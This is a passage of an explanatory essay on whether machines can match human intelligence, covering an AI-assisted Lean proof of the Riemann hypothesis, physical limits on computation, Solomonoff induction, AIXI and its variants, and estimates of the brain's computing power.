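Penrose also claimed more broadly that mathematical understanding is not a computation. If that is true, one might expect that computers could check proofs but not find deep new ones without people. This prediction can be tested, unlike the logical argument, and the most important evidence so far dates from November 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams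 (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly, so the code proves the Riemann hypothesis and not something else. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ran further checks and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines also passed.

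Alpöge's part was substantial. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which he describes setting out to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guiding the work to a setting where they might apply. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

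He gives one example. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which functions replace whole numbers. His method depends on how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it by chaining together many copies of an operation called a theta lift. Claude suggested using about √X links for primes up to a number X, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

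The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points to months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt gives his argument some support. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis that summer. It failed, though it raised the share of the function's zeros that mathematicians can prove obey the hypothesis. The comparison is imperfect because other relevant results appeared between the two attempts.

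Marcus also infers that AGI has not arrived, because if it had, Claude would not have needed a mathematician's guidance. That doesn't follow if AGI means matching a typical person, who could not have proved the hypothesis with any amount of guidance. A better reason for doubt is that models may lack breadth. Williams raises the possibility that they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

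Some critics object that the proof gives people no insight. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must help people understand why a result is true. Shortly after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). This is a fair complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians so far, but it does not support the claim that discovery requires non-computable insight. Claude runs on digital chips, so everything it contributed was computed. Either a computation can produce insight, or a large part of a very hard proof can be found without it.

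A defender of Penrose can still say that Alpöge supplied the essential insight, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. But that is a much narrower claim than that computers cannot make deep discoveries, and the defender would also have to explain why the steps that most impressed Alpöge came from Claude.

The logical argument is unaffected, because the proof lies inside a fixed formal system. A program that listed every valid Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though not in any practical amount of time. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that such a program would never prove, and if Lean's system is consistent, it has such statements too. Lucas accepted that machines could be better than people at ordinary mathematics. In 1961 he already expected them to produce many truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can".

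The successful checking also does not show that anyone can know a system is consistent, which step 3 of his argument requires. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, but the Lean and Mathlib communities note that this proof relies on set theory. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so mathematicians who rely on the checkers have to assume that set theory is consistent.

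## What physics allows any computer to do (from 1961)

A Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, but a real computer does not. Physicists have worked out several limits that apply to every computer, whatever its design, including limits on the heat it must release, how fast it can change state, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can communicate. Brains are physical objects too, so they face the same limits.

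### The heat of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer considered a particle that sits in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. The task is to set the bit to 1, whatever it was before.

Someone who knew where the particle was could make sure it ended up on the right using no net energy. If it was on the left, they could push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolled down the other side. But a computer normally applies the same operation whatever the data, and without friction no single push works for both starting positions. If one did, running the process backwards would take a particle at rest on the right to two different places under the same force, and the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome. A single push can work if there is friction,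 but friction produces heat.

The minimum heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are possible, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, normally by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat at absolute temperature T.

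At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts, roughly what a brain uses, is therefore enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The same minimum applies to any step that loses information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

### Computing without erasing

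Landauer knew that a computer could avoid losing information by recording its inputs at every step. He thought such a machine would be of little use, because the records would fill its memory, and clearing them would release the heat that keeping them had avoided.

His IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) describes a machine that works in three stages. It first runs the program, recording enough at each step to undo that step. It then copies the answer onto blank memory. Finally, it runs the first stage backwards, which removes every record and leaves only the input and the answer.

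To add a column of numbers, for instance, the machine would keep a running total, copy the final total, and then subtract the numbers in reverse order until it returned to zero. This works because, as Bennett pointed out, the record is not random, so the machine that produced it can also remove it step by step without discarding anything unknown.

Landauer's bound therefore applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Bennett's *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) cites idealised models by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli that compute at finite speed with no heat and no errors. Landauer came to agree, writing in *Information is physical* (1991) that no step of a computation has an unavoidable energy requirement. He later listed his own mistakes among the many in the field's history, and in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) he judged that most of the early, plausible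 conjectures about the physical limits of computing had turned out to be wrong.

Reversible computing at least doubles the number of steps when a program is run forwards and then backwards. It also needs extra memory for the records, although Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, note that a machine can reuse much of that memory.

Reversible computing is also slow. In a typical reversible circuit, the heat from each operation is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so running ten times slower produces about a tenth of the heat per operation. Since each device also does a tenth as many operations per second, its power falls a hundredfold. A hundred such devices would use as much power as one at full speed and do ten times as much work. This gives more computing per watt, but requires far more hardware and a task that can be divided among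 many slow devices. According to *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), the share of energy a circuit can reuse could approach 100% as hardware improves, but this would require switches that waste much less energy than transistors do.

Correcting random errors brings back some of Landauer's energy requirement, because the machine has to erase the information about what went wrong. If one operation in a billion fails, it takes about 30 bits to specify which one. At 300 kelvin, 20 watts would then be enough to correct errors in at most 2 × 10²⁹ operations a second, which is 30 million times higher than the limit for a machine that erases a bit at every step. Timing may also require energy. Mabey (2026), in *Quantum computers may pay a price for keeping time*, reports that a quantum computer running on its own internal clock needs a precise clock to compute accurately, and that this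 precision requires dissipating energy.

Cooling the computer doesn't avoid Landauer's bound. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, but a refrigerator has to move the heat to warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. The energy used for refrigeration cancels much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

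### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that a system of mass m can process at most about mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). For one kilogram this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second.

Brute-force search can exceed this limit even on small problems. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's rate for the 4.5 billion years the Earth has existed, would process about 10⁹² bits. Searching every combination of 306 yes-or-no choices would take that many steps.

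Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time when he derived his limit. A sounder argument later gave a limit of about the same size.

### How much information matter can hold

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein published a limit on storage in 1981. A system that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π.

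Bekenstein reached this limit by imagining someone dropping an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the hole gains energy and its surface area grows. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. If the object had held more information than the formula allows, the hole would gain less entropy than the object took with it, so total entropy would fall.

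For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Ordinary objects hold far less. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram in a litre could hold only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and only if all its matter had turned into radiation. Black holes do reach Bekenstein's bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

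Each step a computer takes requires something in it to change into a state distinguishable from the one before. Physicists already knew that the minimum time for this change depends on the spread of the system's possible energies. But a system with little energy on average can still have a very large spread, so that limit alone did not rule out very fast steps at low average energy. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that the change takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

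The proof is short. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the system with energy Eₙ above its lowest level. Quantum mechanics gives the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t as

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) is zero. For any x that is zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term, with x = 2πEₙt/h, and adding the terms up gives

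Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. If S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1, and t must be at least h/4E.

A system can reach this speed by switching back and forth between two states. If it has to pass through a long series of different states, the maximum rate is half that, 2E/h. Each added joule can therefore give a computer at most about 3 × 10³³ more operations a second.

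The theorem's limit on a computer's speed depends on how much energy the computer contains, not how much it uses up. A reversible computer could use the same joule repeatedly.

*The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) combined this limit with the older bound and showed that no tighter limit based on both quantities is possible. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) found that a system with some chance of being in each of its possible states, such as anything in equilibrium with warm surroundings, can never quite reach the limit.

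### Lloyd's "ultimate laptop"

Lloyd applied these results to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², it contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that went into computing, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have a smaller share of the energy.

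Nobody could build such a machine with any known technology. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd also calculated that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the machine would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to radiate the errors away, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the bits changed at the natural rate of interactions between nuclei and electrons, about 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already store single bits on single nuclei and flip them as fast as the energy involved allows. Controlling 10²⁵ nuclei at once would be much harder.

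### The speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a large computer cannot respond to each other instantly. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, during which a modern processor completes several steps. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Such a computer would suit tasks that split into many nearly independent parts, but it could not use most of its speed on a task in which every step depends on the one before.

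Signals in brains travel much more slowly than the speed of light allows. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. The speed of light therefore does not prevent a machine the size of a building from coordinating its parts as quickly as a brain does, although delays between chips still affect how quickly an AI system can be trained.

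### How far today's machines are from the limits

The gaps vary enormously from one limit to another.

| Quantity | Limit | Today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per bit erased, at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | about 10⁻¹⁶ J per operation in a 5-nanometre transistor | about 35,000 times |
| Operations per second, 1 kg turned wholly into energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one Nvidia B200) | about 35 orders of magnitude |
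| Operations per second, 1 kg of ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one Nvidia B200) | about 25 orders of magnitude |
| Bits stored in 1 kg and 1 litre | about 2 × 10³¹ | about 10¹³ (a laptop with a one-terabyte drive) | about 18 orders of magnitude |
| Signal speed | 3 × 10⁸ m/s | about 2 × 10⁸ m/s in optical fibre | 1.5 times |

The transistor figure comes from Reilly and Lloyd. Physics World puts the energy of a switching event in a modern chip in the femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), which would make the gap about ten times wider.

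*How far can we push computing?*, an October 2026 analysis by Volkan Gurses, reaches similar conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduces it by saying that the laws of physics "leave plenty of room for improvement". According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the analysis puts the speed gap at roughly 35 orders of magnitude and calls it the hardest to close. It finds that energy use is closest to its limit, with today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum. That comparison doesn't include the speed of light, which existing machines have nearly reached.

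The speed gap is so wide because nearly all of a chip's energy is locked up in the mass of its atoms, and because a conventional computer uses huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit. A FLOP also takes much more work than flipping one bit. If a 16-bit FLOP involves about a thousand erasures, Landauer's bound would allow about 170,000 times as many FLOP as the B200 now performs with the same kilowatt, even without reversible computing. The limits seemed closer in 2002, when Frank (2002) wrote in *The Physical Limits of Computing* that many of the fundamental ones were only a few decades away.

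### What the limits rule out

These limits do rule out running some programs, such as the lookup table for Turing's test and the chess program that follows every line of play. They also prevent a machine of fixed size from becoming more capable indefinitely just by computing faster.

The physical limits that apply to all matter cannot rule out general intelligence, because the human brain obeys them too. A brain has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so these limits do not imply that general intelligence needs more mass, energy or speed than a brain has.

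This does not prove that a digital computer could do the same with as little energy as a brain uses. A brain doesn't have to compute its own chemistry, whereas a computer simulating that chemistry may need many operations for each molecular event. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a whole human body makes or breaks between 10²⁰ and 10²² molecular bonds a second. Suppose a simulation had to reproduce all of them and erase a million bits for each. At Landauer's limit, the higher figure would require about 29 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply. If each bond instead took a million FLOP on today's B200s, the simulation would need 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 250 times humanity's total power use.

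So the laws of physics allow even a very inefficient simulation, though present chips could not run it. Whether AGI is practical on conventional hardware depends on how much of the brain's activity a program needs to reproduce and how efficient silicon can become, neither of which can be determined from the universal limits.

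## Search and inference as a full recipe for intelligence (from 1964)

Physical limits allow a great deal of computing, but someone still has to find a program that produces general intelligence. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction that needs unlimited computing but no knowledge of the subject. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended it from prediction to action. No computer can run the full version of either method. A reduced version of Hutter's can run in principle, and it suggests that if a generally intelligent program exists, blind search could eventually match it. It is still unclear how much faster than blind search a method can be.

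### Solomonoff induction

Most problems of learning from experience amount to continuing a sequence. For example, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that sorting objects into classes is the same as continuing a list that alternates objects with their classes. Solomonoff's method for continuing a sequence of bits has four steps.

1. Treat every program for some universal Turing machine as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence.
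2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, each with its own weight.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short explanations get the most weight. But the method never rules out a long explanation that fits the data.

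Suppose the data are 0101 and, to keep the example small, that there are only three programs, with made-up lengths.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 000000… | failed at the second bit |
| Repeat 01 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 010101… | predicts 0 |
| Repeat 01011 forever | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 010110… | predicts 1 |

The two remaining weights are in a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If it is 0, the third program fails too. The real method does the same with infinitely many programs.

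Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, known as the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who uses this method and always bets on the likelier bit will make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which belonged to programs that did not predict the right bit. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the shortest program's weight of 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times.

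Rathmanner and Hutter show that the method's probabilities obey a similar bound. If one adds up how far the probability of the correct bit falls short of 1 at every step, the total is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. Most of the errors may come early. For example, if the sequence is a complicated million-bit picture repeated forever, the bound allows about a million mistakes, but very few of them can come after the first copy.

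No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it would have to determine whether each program will ever print the data, which is as hard as the halting problem. Running more programs for longer gives a better approximation, but nobody can tell how close it is.

No predictor that a computer can run could have the same guarantee. For any such predictor, someone could write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each forecast. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of a computable sequence. If computers can simulate brains, the same limit applies to people, so general intelligence cannot require such a guarantee.

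### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a similar method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs at once, giving each program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computer's time, and stops when one of them prints an answer that passes the check. If a program of l bits can find and check an answer in t steps, the whole search takes at most about t·2^l steps.

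Because the factor 2^l stays the same as the problem gets bigger, Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the task, apart from that fixed factor, even if nobody knows what that program is. If P equals NP, Levin's search can already find the evidence for any "yes" answer to an NP problem in tractable time. But if the best program were 1,000 bits long, the fixed factor would be about 10³⁰¹, which would make the search useless in practice.

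*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes Levin's method as the optimal search for approximating Solomonoff induction. It suggests measuring complexity as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which a computer can calculate. By this measure, doubling the running time adds as much complexity as lengthening the program by one bit.

### AIXI

General intelligence requires action as well as prediction. Hutter introduced an agent called AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a report from March 2000. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an input xₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible by the last cycle, m. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives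 a formula for each action, which in slightly simplified notation is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" or "Σ" show what it ranges over, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program that responds to actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the inputs x₁ to xₘ, so it is Solomonoff's weight for one possible history. The square brackets contain the future reward in that history.

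The remaining terms work backwards from the last cycle to the present, much as the perfect chess program does. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each max picks the agent's best action at that point. The "arg max" gives the best action for the current cycle.

By construction, no agent can expect more reward than AIXI in a weighted average over all computable environments. But AIXI does not do best in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two worlds where the first action leads to either reward forever or none, and the right action in one world is the wrong one in the other. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here.

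Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every possible way of acting has this property when the comparison covers all computable environments, so having it is very little evidence that an agent is good.

### A version that a computer could run

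AIXI is uncomputable because it relies on Solomonoff's weights. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program's estimates are never too high.
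2. In each cycle, it runs all these programs for up to t steps each.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that is within the limits and has such a proof. He concludes that, roughly speaking, if a computer can solve the problem of AI, this algorithm solves it. The proof requirement could exclude a good program, because there might be no short proof that its estimates are sound.

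Each cycle takes about t·2^l steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, t is a million steps, and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. One cycle then takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. 100 bits encodes only about 12 characters of text. Even an Earth-sized computer running at Bremermann's limit for 4.5 billion years could not complete a cycle if l were above about 285 bits.

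Searching for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. The search takes about L²·2^L steps for proofs of up to L bits. Even if 200 bits were enough, this first stage would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years on the same computer.

Physical limits therefore rule out AIXItl for any program of interesting size. This does not show that AGI needs as much computation, since the factor 2^l comes from finding a good program, not from running it. Hutter does worry that evolution may have stored information in human genes that no short algorithm could rediscover in a reasonable time.

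An algorithm can sometimes take account of a huge number of hypotheses without going through them one by one. Rathmanner and Hutter describe one called context tree weighting, which considers only rules that predict the next bit from the last few bits. If a rule can use up to the last ten bits, there are about 10¹⁸¹ ways to choose how many of them matter in each situation. The algorithm calculates the exact weighted average over all of these by updating 11 points in one tree for each new bit.

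A practical approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines this algorithm with a method that plans by sampling possible futures. Rathmanner and Hutter call its results promising. But it gains its speed by leaving out nearly all the programs that AIXI considers.

### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the theory into a definition. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

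Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

Simpler environments get more weight because intelligent reasoning normally favours simple explanations. For example, if an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers, but it gives 58 next.

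AIXI has, by definition, the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledges that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. But Genewein and colleagues use it to picture intelligence as a continuum, with AIXI at the top and a typical person below. AIXI's uncomputability is therefore no obstacle to building a machine that matches a person.

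### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible data. After any given string of bits, as many possible sequences continue with a 0 as with a 1, so any rule for guessing the next bit is right half the time on average. This seems to make a general learner impossible.

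Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the theorems treat pure noise as at least as likely as a world with patterns. If every raven so far has been black, hardly anyone thinks the next is as likely to be white as black. Solomonoff's weights favour worlds with patterns, without specifying which patterns.

This reply assumes that the world has some structure. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption from experience without circular reasoning. But people depend on it too, since they could not learn anything in a world of pure noise. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that machines cannot match people.

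### The choice of universal machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator and raises Solomonoff's limit on mistakes by at most a constant.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that this constant can be enormous. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest starting the sequence with existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, so that the method has plenty of data before it makes its first real prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible machine.

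AIXI has no such protection, because its actions determine what data it gets. Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can make it follow almost any rule, such as never leaving a room. On that machine, about half or more of the initial weight goes to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI then obeys as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. Since it never breaks the rule, it never gets evidence that breaking it is harmless.

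The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness. With a suitable choice of machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum and a simple program close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, but note that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem.

This is a serious objection to calling AIXI the most intelligent agent possible. The recipe needs sensible starting assumptions, and nobody has found a mathematical way to identify them. But it is not an argument against AGI, because engineers can choose the starting assumptions or train a system on a lot of real-world data.

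### An agent that cannot model itself

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. As a result, it cannot reason correctly about itself as part of the world or about other agents like it. AIXItl has a similar limitation because it takes far longer to run than any of the programs it considers.

Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and others extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. A more basic reply is that the problem comes from demanding perfection. An ordinary program can read its own code and roughly predict its own behaviour, and people's self-knowledge is also approximate.

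### The bitter lesson

Universal search suggests that enough computing can make up for a lack of insight. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI supports a similar conclusion. He observed that researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. General methods that could use more computing eventually did much better.

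Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded about 20 years later. He concludes that researchers should build in methods of search and learning rather than their own discoveries.

Genewein and colleagues accept that scaling has been important, but reply that adding computing power to plain brute force fails in nearly every realistic task, including chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by 35. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only about two turns further.

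A standard technique called alpha-beta pruning does much better. Once it finds a reply that shows a move to be bad, it skips the remaining replies to that move. It reaches the same result as the full search, but if it examines the best moves first, it can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes at that speed, brute force would cover about seven turns, while ideal pruning would cover nearly 14.

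Sutton's argument still holds despite this objection, because pruning is a general method that benefits from more computing. His own examples include some built-in structure, such as the convolution used in modern vision systems, which applies the same small filter all over an image. The history he describes is good evidence that general methods improve with more computing, but it doesn't show that faster chips could make up for a poor search method.

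### Pretraining as approximate universal inference

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, argue that today's AI systems may already follow a rough version of the AIXI recipe. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Each prediction receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. A probability of 1/8, for example, gives a penalty of 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

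The penalty is also the number of bits an ideal code based on the model would need to store that piece of text, so better prediction means better compression. Solomonoff induction is the ideal case, since its total penalty on any computable sequence is at most about K bits. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe pretraining as a resource-limited approximation to universal compression that improves with scale.

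They also cite work showing that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Adding explicit planning and search would then produce a general agent. On this basis, they suggest that current methods could perhaps go beyond human-level AGI to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier.

They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning reliably. It is also unclear how closely the planning that developers add to language models resembles what the theory requires.

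The biggest gap is the assumption that models are expressive enough and training methods powerful enough. Solomonoff's limit on mistakes holds because the correct program is always among the hypotheses. Training a neural network gradually adjusts one set of numbers, and nothing in the theory guarantees that it will arrive at a good program. Some critics argue that finding one is NP-hard.

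## How much computing a brain or evolution amounts to (from 1988)

Researchers have no settled theory of how much computing general intelligence needs, but they can make estimates from two natural examples, the human brain and evolution. Human brains have general intelligence and run on about 20 watts, and evolution produced them without any insight into how they work. Researchers can use estimates of the brain's computing to gauge how fast a computer would have to be to run AGI, and estimates of evolution's computing to gauge how much a search for AGI might take.

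### Scaling up from the retina

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computer vision programs with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He set out the calculation again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second (10⁶ × 10 × 100). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

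Moravec expected computers this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He was roughly right, since graphics cards that cost one or two thousand dollars can now do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Moravec's estimate probably leaves out some of what the retina does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) points out that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different levels of light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the signals of individual retinal cells, and covering a whole retina this way would take about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But these networks may be much bigger than the task requires. The retina is also unusual among parts of the brain, because it probably learns less and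 its signals flow mostly in one direction.

### Counting synapses

A more common method starts from the signals between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to its synapses, the junctions where it connects to other neurons. Carlsmith estimates how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and how much arithmetic it takes to model each arrival.

| Quantity | Low | High |
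|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Arrivals at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arrival | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The firing rates are lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith bases them mainly on the brain's energy use. According to calculations in one study he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

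The low figure of one FLOP per arriving spike treats the spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for how the resulting current rises and fades, which one researcher put at 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning, which changes the strengths of synapses over time.

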